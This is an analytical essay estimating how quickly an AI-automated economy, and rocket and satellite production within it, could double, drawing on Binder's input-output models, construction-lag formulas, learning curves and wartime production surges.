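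Another reason several writers think chips will limit growth is that chip factories are slow and expensive to build. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) puts the price of an advanced plant above $10 billion and describes an old rule that the price doubles every four years. These plants depend on extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and are made by one Dutch company, ASML. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* says ASML makes about 65 a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and argues that AI engineers alone could not remove this limit because ASML's suppliers need time to grind optics and assemble parts. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that, of the feedback loops that could speed up AI, chip production probably has the longest delay.

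Binder, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, replied that chip-making is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. If demand for lithography machines doubled every year and each took 18 months to build, ASML would have to start 2.8 times as many machines each year as it finished. That would tie up money and factory space, but it would not stop growth. Part of the lead time may also be time spent on a waiting list, which doesn't slow growth if companies order early.

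This answers the objection for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. It is less convincing for the first few doublings, when ASML and its suppliers would have to increase output from 65 machines a year. djbinder also conceded that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, though he expected them to fall quickly. At those higher costs, the computing needed to replace one worker would cost about $3.3 million instead of $3,300.

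### Running down mines and oilfields

Rapid growth would force companies to mine poorer ores, which takes more equipment per tonne of metal. Among the main industrial metals, the problem is most serious for copper. Mined ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains 0.5 percent today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy five times larger would need ore with 0.25 percent, at twice the capital per tonne of copper. At ten times today's economy, the ore would be close to the point where copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, and iron is so plentiful that its cost would barely rise. Binder estimates that all metals together would reduce growth by only 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

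Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Binder therefore models an economy that runs on electricity. Without construction lags, it grows at 0.50 a year on nuclear power or 0.45 on solar power with four hours of batteries, compared with 0.79 on fossil fuels. The solar figure is optimistic, since four hours of storage would not power factories through a night.

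The headline rate of 0.59 accounts for this only roughly, by doubling the capital needed for mining and drilling. Without lags, that adjustment gives a growth rate of 0.70, well above Binder's figures for an electric economy. If lags slow the electric economy in the same proportion, its growth rate falls to about 0.38–0.42, and it doubles in 1.6 to 1.8 years. This slower rate is the better figure for a long expansion using today's methods, because oil runs short within about two doublings.

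Binder also repeated the calculation for 18 OECD countries, with free labour and present schedules. He excluded Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. The other 16 average 0.54, ranging from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. The figure for the United States is 0.54 in this comparison instead of 0.61, because the international tables have only 45 industries. The American result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of American data, but any error in the method would affect every country's figure.

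### Why construction lags limit fast growth

A construction lag is the delay between committing materials to a new plant and the start of production there. It is usually shorter than the building time. If builders use materials evenly over a year, the average beam or machine sits idle for only six months before the plant opens. Binder assumes average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The building lag therefore corresponds to a one-year project, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory faster, in 168 days.

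The effect is easiest to see in an economy with one product. Let *K*(*t*) be the number of machines in service, and suppose each makes *k* new machines a year. If every new machine waits *L* years before it starts work, then the machines entering service now are the ones made *L* years ago:

d*K*/d*t* = *k* × *K*(*t* − *L*)

For steady growth at rate *g*, *K* is proportional to e^(*gt*). Substituting this gives:

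*g* × e^(*gt*) = *k* × e^(*g*(*t* − *L*))

Dividing both sides by e^(*gt*) leaves:

*g* = *k* × e^(−*gL*)

The growth rate *g* appears on both sides of the equation because a delay reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster. You can solve the equation by hand if you start with *g* = *k* on the right, calculate a new *g*, and repeat until it settles. With *k* = 1 and a lag of half a year, the first three values are 0.61, 0.74 and 0.69, and they settle at 0.70.

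The next table gives the resulting doubling times in months.

| New machines per machine per year (*k*) | No lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.6 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 23.6 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

Without a lag, machines that work 16 times as fast cut the doubling time to a sixteenth. With a one-year lag, they cut it only to between a quarter and a fifth. Taking logarithms of the equation shows why:

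*g* = ln(*k* / *g*) / *L*

For a given *k*/*g*, growth is inversely proportional to the lag but increases only logarithmically with machine speed. In a slow economy with *k* = 0.5 and a one-year lag, making the machines twice as fast shortens the doubling time by 8.9 months, while halving the lag shortens it by 3.2 months. At *k* = 4, halving the lag saves slightly more time than doubling the speed. A projection that assumes very productive factories therefore needs equally careful assumptions about how long they take to build.

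In Binder's full model, lags cut growth in emergency use from 0.70 to 0.59. Longer lags would reduce growth further. Before accounting for costlier mining, growth is 0.66 with a lag of six months for buildings and about a month for equipment, but 0.48 if the building lag is two years.

### How much people consume

The last row of Binder's results comes from the Ramsey model, a standard way to weigh consumption now against consumption later:

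actual growth = (maximum growth − *ρ*) / *η*

*ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. His figures correspond to a *ρ* of 0.1 and an *η* of 1.5. Most estimates of *η* lie between 1 and 2. With *ρ* unchanged, that range would give a doubling time in emergency use of 1.4 to 2.8 years.

A common objection is that people will not want so much output. *AI anxiety*, from Faster, Please!, argues that richer societies choose more leisure and spend more on health care, education and other services that are hard to automate, so the slowest sector limits growth. More leisure would do little to slow production if machines do the work. Binder accepts that human services would become relatively expensive but measures physical output rather than GDP, and expensive services don't prevent factories from building more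 factories.

He also estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary consumption could absorb at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend much more on the rivalries and ideological projects mentioned earlier. If two countries with equal output could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years.

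### Older and cheaper production methods

The rates so far assume that robots make things the way Americans did in 2017, when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part of his series, Binder lets manufacturers choose other existing methods that suit cheap labour and scarce capital.

An automated economy can easily do without offices, canteens and drivers' cabs. It could also run every plant more like the best ones. American plants at the 90th percentile of productivity make about 50 percent more than average plants from the same inputs, but only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management.

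Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, output grows a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so for most of that time the machine contributes almost nothing to the total. Manufacturers would do better to build more machines that last a few years each.

Old factories suit this economy well. For seventy years, manufacturers have replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of product. As a result, the Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. If labour is nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery. Binder identifies 97 industries whose products are comparable across the decades and uses a computer to choose the best methods from 1947, 1963,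 1972, 1987 or 2017.

| Methods allowed | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, without offices and other provisions for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus better-run plants, less durable equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without provisions for people | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, plus better-run plants and less durable equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months or slightly less |

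Binder's central estimate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of 4 to 8 months. These figures assume emergency use, no regulatory delays and construction as fast as anyone has achieved. They leave out consumption and the extra cost of depleted mines. Applying the Ramsey formula with the same *ρ* and *η* lengthens the doubling time to about 7 to 14 months.

The evidence for the individual changes varies in strength. A factory without people plainly needs no offices, but estimates of how easily labour can replace machinery come from small changes in wages, and Binder applies them to a fall of more than 90 percent. The upper ends of the ranges use limits on how cheaply engineers could build each type of equipment. The AI model Claude guessed these limits without measurements, although using them adds only 0.13 to 0.15 to the growth rate. Combining methods from different decades is also riskier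 than the calculation suggests, because nobody has run a 1947 steel mill with robots or tested whether its steel would suit modern machine tools.

### Economists' forecasts and the question of likelihood

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. One widely cited analysis put the gain to American GDP at about 1 percent over a decade. Binder criticizes it for in effect assuming that AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level. He thinks that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen.

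*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most direct case for slower growth. In its model, production depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. Machines may improve enormously at most tasks, but the tasks left to people still hold back growth because people improve slowly. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all of production and so reproduce themselves. The two results are compatible, since they differ mainly on whether people still do something essential. As the section on labour showed, growth stops after a few doublings if people must still do even 5 percent of the work. Binder replies that an economy 20 times larger would probably automate the rest, which is plausible for assembling machines but less so for tasks that the law reserves for people.

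Falling research productivity is a weaker objection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that new ideas are becoming harder to find, which undercuts forecasts that rely on research accelerating further research. Binder's growth rates don't depend on new ideas once automation exists, although inventing capable robots may require many.

A person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because we can't tell from the input-output tables whether AI will learn to do every job in a steel mill, or whether governments will let it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive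 growth this century at about even. A doubling time of one or two years is therefore a conditional estimate, and a forecast also needs a probability that the conditions hold.

Binder argues that slow adoption and regulation would delay an industrial explosion rather than prevent it, because countries that banned the robots would fall behind those that allowed them. The effect on a long projection depends on whether the delay happens once or in every generation. If companies take five years to adopt the technology, the final date moves back five years. A two-year wait for a permit may add nothing if builders can apply two years ahead. But if inspectors kept every finished factory closed for six months, the construction lag would be six months longer in all forty doublings.

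## Allowing for better technology

The growth rates so far assume that manufacturers use existing methods. Binder expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones and would invent better methods. A projection can allow for this by making each doubling shorter than the one before. This requires estimates of how quickly doubling times shrink and where they stop shrinking. The best-studied limit on how short they can get is energy.

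### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is the time a power system needs to generate the energy that was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if everything except energy were free, an economy running on such panels could not exceed:

maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

Here that is 0.1 a day, or a doubling time of 6.9 days.

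One commenter on Forethought's note put the payback time of today's panels at one to four years and concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. Another replied that physics doesn't require such a long payback, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two. Binder also finds payback times of around a year for present-day power sources, but most of a solar panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors.

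### A solar power system built to last one year

In the fourth part of his series (2026), Binder designs a much lighter system that lasts only a year, because durability is mostly wasted in a fast-growing industry.

The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. It has two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and most of the remaining material protects them. In a sunny place, the film would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre and take a little over a day to generate the energy used to make it. Binder assumes 25 percent efficiency. The laboratory record for this type of cell is 28 percent, but nobody yet makes such panels on a large scale.

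Copper cables carry the current to converters, which raise the voltage for aluminium transmission lines on steel towers. Without storage, the lines have to carry the midday peak, so they need about 2.5 times as much conductor. Batteries therefore save energy overall when the power has to travel farther than about 500 to 1,000 km.

The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 percent of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90 percent for lithium-ion batteries, but they take far less energy to make. One of their catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Simpler catalysts would lower the efficiency to about 50 percent.

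The table gives the days needed to repay each part of the system with storage, using today's energy costs for materials.

| Part | Used on the spot | Sent 1,000 km | Sent 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Wiring and converters | 0.8 | 6.6 | 23.8 |
| Storage | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Total | 4.3 | 10.4 | 28.4 |

Better chemistry could shorten these times by a factor of three or four at most. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for extracting each material from its natural source, and at that minimum the 1,000 km system would take 3.4 days to produce the energy used to make it. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum and have barely improved in decades.

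### Adding the factories and the delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in 7.2 days if its factories cost nothing. But factories take energy to build too, and in a fast-growing industry most of them are too new to have spread that energy over much output. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, must run for 16 days before the energy in its output equals the energy used to build it. If the industry grows at rate *g*, the average factory is 1/*g* days old, so faster growth adds more factory energy to every product:

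*g* × (*a* + *b* × *g*) = 1

Here *a* is the payback time without factories, and *b* measures how much energy the factories embody. With *a* = 10.4 days and *b* = 154 days², growth is 0.054 a day and the doubling time is 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building plants lengthen it to 16 days. Binder also considers versions without storage or long-distance transmission. The doubling time of all four versions stays between about ten days and a month, even with up to twelve days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain.

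The factory estimates are less certain than the panel design. Claude sized the plants and estimated that most would take two or three weeks to build. If each took 168 days, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did, the same method would give a doubling time of about a month. It would also give about a month if the plants needed as much capital per unit of output as today's factories, and roughly two months with both changes. Even under these much less favourable assumptions, the power system would double much faster than today's economy could.

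Such growth could not last long on Earth, however. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts), and covering all land with these panels would supply about 6,000, which is only 8.4 doublings more. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the perovskite contains, would run out before the system supplied four times today's power. Iodine could come from seawater, but the caesium shortage would probably require a different design. Binder's figures imply that known copper resources would run out when panels covered a little over a quarter of the land, although he expects copper to run short only when they cover most of it.

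### Whether robots, chips and vehicles could keep pace

Epoch AI praises Binder's design as the only public example it knows of someone working out how hard a future technology would be to build with AI labour. But the design covers only a power system and the plants that build it. A self-reproducing industry also needs robots, chips and vehicles, which have longer supply chains and need more precise manufacturing. Binder thinks these could plausibly slow growth more than energy does, but he has no comparable estimate for them.

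His model of the present economy suggests that cheap energy alone would not let the whole economy double in weeks. With robots doing the work and energy free, maximum growth rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limit growth, so those industries would have to improve as much as power generation for the economy to double in weeks.

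Chip production may be the hardest to speed up in the early years. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, estimates that chip output would grow by 8.4–9.1 percent a year instead of 7 percent, even if AI worked ten times as fast as people and humanoid robots were available immediately. At 9.1 percent, output would double in eight years. The estimate covers only the next two or three years, so it is much better evidence for the first doubling than for the tenth.

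### How experience could shorten doubling times

Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how quickly doubling times would shrink. They reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, the robot population can grow twice as fast. In the studies they collect for Forethought, halving costs takes 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries and 2 to 10 in energy. For the whole economy, the figure is three doublings of cumulative research spending. They conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

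Let *r* be the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before. If it takes *n* doublings to halve the doubling time, then:

*r* = 2^(−1/*n*)

One, three and five doublings give an *r* of 0.50, 0.79 and 0.87, respectively. If the doubling time falls in proportion to cost, *r* is one minus the learning rate. A 20 percent learning rate gives 0.80, and the 6 percent measured within rocket families gives 0.94.

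Doubling times won't fall in proportion to cost if construction lags stay the same. With the six-month lag in the earlier table, three doublings of machine productivity cut the doubling time from 11.8 months to 7.3, 4.9 and then 3.5. If each productivity doubling takes three doublings of output, *r* starts at about 0.85 and rises to 0.89. For *r* to stay at 0.79, experience would have to shorten construction as well as make machines cheaper.

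AI might also learn faster than people. In the comments on Forethought's note, Davidson guesses that a superintelligent AI would learn ten times as much from each robot built. He treats this as a one-time gain, equivalent to skipping 3.3 doublings of experience. At an *r* of 0.8, that would roughly halve every later doubling time without changing *r*. Another commenter expected a permanently steeper learning curve, since good engineers can find on the first attempt what others find by trial and error. Davidson conceded that this was possible. They also discussed whether learning stops when a technology matures, in which case *r* would move towards 1 until research produced a new design.

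Davidson and Hadshar calculate how much production experience could speed up robot doublings before Earth's energy supply stopped further growth. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, a billion times as many. If the first doubling takes a year, the last one before that limit would take a few days at their slow learning rate, a few hours at the middle rate and less than a second at the fast rate.

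The calculation depends heavily on counting experience from the small number of humanoids. Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly, and industries such as steel and mining have already had most of their easy doublings. Total energy use can double only about nine more times before reaching the same sunlight limit. Over those nine doublings, a one-year doubling time would fall to about six weeks at the middle learning rate and about three and a half months at the slow one.

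### What fast-breeding organisms show

Living things can reproduce much faster than any of these factories. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use flies and rats to estimate the greatest possible speed of an industrial explosion, because animals with brains might do more complicated work than bacteria. They originally called days or weeks an upper bound.

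One commenter objected that the fly comparison should give a lower bound on the possible speed, because evolution doesn't necessarily produce the fastest design. Machines can go faster than cheetahs, for example. Davidson agreed that he had been wrong to call it an upper bound, but he didn't accept that it was a lower bound either. Engineers might do better than evolution, but flies might also be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy.

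Some complex organisms replicate in days, so an estimate that a machine economy would copy itself every few months could be conservative, according to the summary of Shulman's argument in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Epoch AI accepts that animals prove fast physical doubling is possible, but calls the comparison "weak evidence and prone to reference class tennis", meaning that each side can pick the comparison that suits it.

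Epoch AI's criticism is persuasive, because an animal has a much easier task than an industry. A fruit fly eats sugars and proteins made by other organisms, and it produces only more flies. An automated industry has to smelt its own metal and make chips, motors and rockets. Duckweed is a better comparison because it collects its own energy, but it can't generate electricity or build anything that does. Biology shows that doubling in days breaks no physical law, but it doesn't show whether a complete industry could do it.

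### Why smaller machines could copy themselves faster

Halving a machine's length, width and height leaves it with a quarter of the surface area and an eighth of the mass. If material enters at the same speed, the smaller machine can take in twice as much for its weight, so it processes its own weight in half the time. By the same scaling, a machine a thousand times smaller in each dimension could process its own weight a thousand times faster. Forethought's note cites similar arguments by the engineer Eric Drexler and suggests that an industrial explosion might end with nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble a wide range of products.

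But the energy needed to make a kilogram of metal or plastic doesn't fall just because the machines are smaller. Suppose each square metre of Binder's film delivers 40 watts and supports one kilogram of machinery that takes 20 MJ to make. Producing another kilogram takes 5.8 days of power. If each square metre supports ten kilograms, producing another ten takes 58 days. Small machines also produce more heat for their weight when they work faster, and they still need materials delivered and their output combined into large objects.

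Binder concludes that nanotechnology would still need weeks to double if it stored power overnight and sent it across a country. He can't rule out energy production doubling in several days if it did everything locally. His estimate excludes machines that build with atomic precision. Nobody has yet shown that such machines could run an industry.

### Adding up shrinking doublings

If the first doubling takes *T* and each one after that takes a fraction *r* of the one before, *N* doublings take:

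total time = *T* × (1 − *r*^*N*) / (1 − *r*)

The total time never exceeds *T* / (1 − *r*), however many doublings there are. With a first doubling of one year, that limit is 5 years if *r* is 0.8 and 20 years if *r* is 0.95. Small errors in *r* matter more as it approaches 1. Raising *r* from 0.95 to 0.96 increases the limit from 20 to 25 years, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 adds only about three months.

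The formula allows infinitely many doublings in a finite time, so a projection must also set a minimum doubling time. Without one, if *r* is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year, the fortieth takes less than an hour and a half. The next table gives the years needed for forty doublings, again starting with a one-year doubling.

| Minimum doubling time | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.95 | *r* = 1 |
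|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 40 |
| 2 weeks | 5.8 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 40 |
| 1 month | 7.0 | 10.5 | 17.4 | 40 |
| 3 months | 12.2 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 40 |
| 6 months | 21.0 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 40 |

If doubling times can't fall below six months, the speed of learning hardly matters as long as *r* is no higher than 0.95. If they can fall to two weeks, the total time depends almost entirely on *r*. Binder's power system supports a minimum of a few weeks for energy, but applying that to the whole industry assumes that chips, robots and vehicles improve just as much. If production of those can't double in less than three months, forty doublings at an *r* of 0.8 take about 12 years, compared with 6 for a two-week minimum.

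## Converting an economy-wide rate into rocket and satellite output

Rockets and satellites use so little of the world's output that they can grow much faster than the economy for a while, as companies move steel, chips, workers and money over from other uses. Once they take up a large share, they can grow only about as fast as the economy does. In doublings, the relation is:

doublings of hardware = doublings of total output + log₂(final share / starting share)

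Going from 0.1 percent of output to 10 percent is a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings. The present share appears to be smaller than 0.1 percent. *State of Satellite Production at Scale* (2026), a report by the software vendor Epsilon3, puts the satellite manufacturing market at $21.8 billion in 2025. Adding the OECD's $12–16 billion for launches gives about $36 billion, or 0.03 percent of a world economy of roughly $117 trillion. Reaching 10 percent from there takes 8.3 doublings.

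This share is a rough estimate. Epsilon3 puts SpaceX's output at about five Starlinks a day, half the rate in SpaceX's filing, and the market total may leave out satellites that SpaceX builds for itself. Adding all $8.0 billion of SpaceX's capital spending on rockets and Starlink would raise the share by about a fifth and reduce the number of doublings by only 0.3.

Space hardware's share of the economy could also exceed 10 percent. NASA's budget peaked below 1 percent of American GDP during the Apollo programme, while the Second World War took more than a third. But even an economy that made nothing except space hardware would get only 3.3 more doublings than one that devoted 10 percent to it.

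Hardware output grows faster than the economy while hardware's share of the economy is rising, and this temporary boost can be mistaken for a permanent one. Suppose the economy doubles every year while hardware's share climbs from 0.03 to 10 percent over five years. Hardware output then doubles about 13.4 times, or once every four and a half months. When the share stops rising, the doubling time returns to a year. The rising share accounts for only about 8.4 doublings, so if a project needs forty doublings of hardware output, nearly 32 must still come from economic growth.

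### A surge with human workers

Companies would probably start expanding before robots could do all the work. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares manufacturers' annual output multipliers before and after sudden jumps in demand. The table adds the ratio of the two multipliers and the doubling time after each jump.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
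|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
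| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière use ratios of 1.4 to 2.2, from the cases they consider most comparable to robots. The mass launched to orbit grew by 25 percent in 2025, a multiplier of 1.25. Multiplying 1.25 by these ratios gives annual multipliers of 1.75 to 2.75, so launched mass would double every 8 to 15 months instead of every three years.

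Starlink's history is direct evidence of how fast satellite output can grow, whereas Denain and Rivière mention satellites only as a more distant comparison for robots. By BryceTech's percentages, the mass of broadband satellites launched rose from about 32 tonnes in 2019 to 2,140 tonnes in 2025, doubling once a year on average. SpaceX alone launched 1,005 tonnes of its own payloads in 2023, which implies a doubling time of about ten months over the first four years. Growth then slowed, with SpaceX's own payloads increasing only 1.9-fold over the next two years, to 1,901 tonnes. A company with human workers can therefore match the wartime rates, at least while it is building a new industry from almost nothing.

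Building new factories would delay the surge. Denain and Rivière estimate that builders in China could finish a robot factory in six to nine months if cost didn't matter, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker. Ford switched one in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. A satellite maker could convert plants too, but rockets need test stands and launch pads, which car plants don't have.

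Scarce parts can also limit production. Denain and Rivière calculate the limit for each part by dividing the world's annual output of it by the number each robot needs. Factories make about 3 million precision planetary gearboxes a year and a humanoid robot uses six, so existing supply could support at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are plentiful enough for far more. The same calculation would work for satellites, with solar cells, thrusters and laser links in place of gearboxes.

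If a demand shock came at the end of 2027, the historical ratios alone would put humanoid production at 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for the limits on factories and gearboxes, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5–3 million clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible, so the ratios overshoot their plausible range by one to two doublings. They are unsure whether the past cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, because wartime governments could order whole industries to convert, but robots that replaced manual labour would be worth more than anything in the table.

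Robot production matters to space hardware because a self-reproducing economy can't start without robots. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output has been doubling every six months. But that trend started from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Robot arms are a mature product, with about 570,000 made in 2025 and a doubling time of eight years. Neither rate is a good guide to how fast production would grow if robots could suddenly do most manual work.

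### Directing workers with AI

AI could also raise output by directing human workers. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI advises them and coordinates whole factories. To the twofold gain from better workers and the threefold gain from better-run firms mentioned earlier, they add a doubling of the manual workforce as displaced office workers join it. Together, these gains would multiply physical output about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. The change requires no new robots, so it could come early, although they expect regulation and people's ability to adapt to affect its speed.

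A tenfold increase is probably too high an estimate, because it assumes that output depends only on labour. Twice as many workers who are each twice as productive supply four times as much labour, but they still share the same machines. If labour accounts for 60 percent of value added, a standard production function (Cobb–Douglas) gives an increase of 4^0.6, or 2.3 times. Better management might also add less than Davidson and Hadshar assume. The figures Binder uses for American plants suggest a gain of about 15 percent from the improvements AI could supply. Together, the two gains give 2.6 times as much output, or 1.4 doublings.

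The gain may be smaller still for space hardware. Much of the threefold improvement in organizations comes from bringing average firms up to the level of the best, but SpaceX, which launches 82 percent of the world's payload mass, is arguably already the best firm in its industry. Davidson and Hadshar also lowered their doubling time for factories from two years to about one partly because of the same improvements in workers and management. A projection that starts with a tenfold gain and then uses the one-year figure counts those improvements twice.

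### How a self-reproducing economy gets started

Once robots can do every job, investors can build an automated sector that makes its own factories and workers. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple model of this. Let *K* be the sector's capital and *Y* the annual output of the existing economy, which stays constant. Investors put a fraction *f* of *Y* into the sector each year. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital also grows at *g*, the Von Neumann growth rate (the fastest its production methods allow):

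d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

If the sector starts with nothing, the solution is:

*K* = (*fY* / *g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Suppose each dollar of annual output requires *κ* dollars of capital. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when *K* = *κY*. Substituting that into the solution and rearranging gives:

*t* = (1 / *g*) × ln(1 + *gκ* / *f*)

With *g* at 0.59 and *κ* at 3, roughly today's American ratio, this gives 4.5 years if *f* is 13 percent and 12.7 years if it is 0.1 percent. These results are close to Binder's rounded figures of five and twelve years. The amount invested has so little effect because *f* is inside the logarithm.

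If investors gave an automated industry only the 0.03 percent of world output that now goes on satellites and launches, about $36 billion a year, the industry would match today's world economy in about 15 years under the formula. That is optimistic, because $36 billion a year is too little to buy a full set of mines, steelworks and chip plants of efficient size. The money would also have to go into building factories, whereas customers now spend it on satellites.

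Binder's more detailed model covers 71 industries and keeps consumption at or above today's level. He uses energy output to measure the size of the economy because every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. Energy output first doubles after 2.4 years if plants run around the clock, new ones take no time to build, and all output above today's consumption goes into growth. The next table shows what happens when people save less and construction takes time.

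| Share of output saved | Construction lag | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | none | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | over 3.3 years |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. The second takes little more than half as long, because by then the economy makes far more machinery and metal. Saving more than about 70 percent of output barely helps, since the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Converting old buildings and equipment shortens the time by a few months at most. Much of that capital is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and people still need most of the rest.

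Satellite output is easier to double than energy output because, at its present level, doubling it takes almost none of the economy's construction capacity, while doubling energy output takes a large part.

The model has about 20 million robots in use by year 4. That fits the production levels Denain and Rivière call plausible, but the lower levels they call clearly achievable would probably not supply that many. Binder also assumes that investors redirect their money immediately and that builders already know how to construct plants with robots. Both assumptions make the first doubling come too early. But companies might have shifted towards robots and machinery before full automation, which would shorten the transition.

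The turnpike theorem, an economics result that Binder relies on, also bears on when to start making satellites. It implies that a planner with a distant goal should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired product near the end. Suppose an economy can grow at 0.59 a year when it reinvests everything. If it gives 10 percent of output to satellites for ten years, it grows about 200-fold and makes satellites worth 38 years of today's total output. If it reinvests everything for nine years and makes only satellites in the tenth, it reaches the same size but makes about five times as many. A real economy couldn't convert all its factories overnight, so it would have to start switching earlier. Even so, low satellite output in the first few years wouldn't show that a large space programme was behind schedule.

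### One path from today's output

The following example follows satellite output through the three phases: a surge with human workers, the shift to a self-reproducing economy, and growth at the same rate as the economy. Year 0 is when robots and AI can first do every job, although few of the robots exist yet.

Demand for satellites jumps three years before year 0. Launched mass grows by another 25 percent while companies build factories, then doubles in each of the next two years. From year 0, the economy follows Binder's case with half of output saved and a six-month construction lag. Space hardware's share of output rises steadily to 10 percent by year 6.6 and stays there. After that, the economy doubles every two years, slightly faster than the 2.2 years Binder gives for an economy that consumes part of its output.

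| Year | World output (today = 1) | Hardware's share | Mass launched per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.03% | 2,700 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.04% | 3,400 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.16% | 14,000 |
| 4.3 | 2 | 2.4% | 410,000 |
| 6.6 | 4 | 10% | 3.5 million |
| 8.6 | 8 | 10% | 7 million |
| 10.6 | 16 | 10% | 14 million |
| 16.6 | 128 | 10% | 110 million |

Between years 0 and 6.6, launched mass doubles eight times, or about every ten months. Six of those doublings come from the rising share and two from economic growth. Extending the ten-month trend past year 6.6 would give 110 million tonnes a year by about year 11, more than five years too early.

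The early surge has almost no effect on the later dates. By year 6.6, output depends only on the size of the economy, hardware's share of it and the cost of a tonne. Without the surge, the share would have to rise faster to reach 10 percent on time, with launched mass doubling about every eight months instead of every ten. The final share affects the later dates much more. Each later level of output would arrive 6.6 years later than in the table if the share stopped at 1 percent, and 4.6 years earlier if it reached 50 percent.

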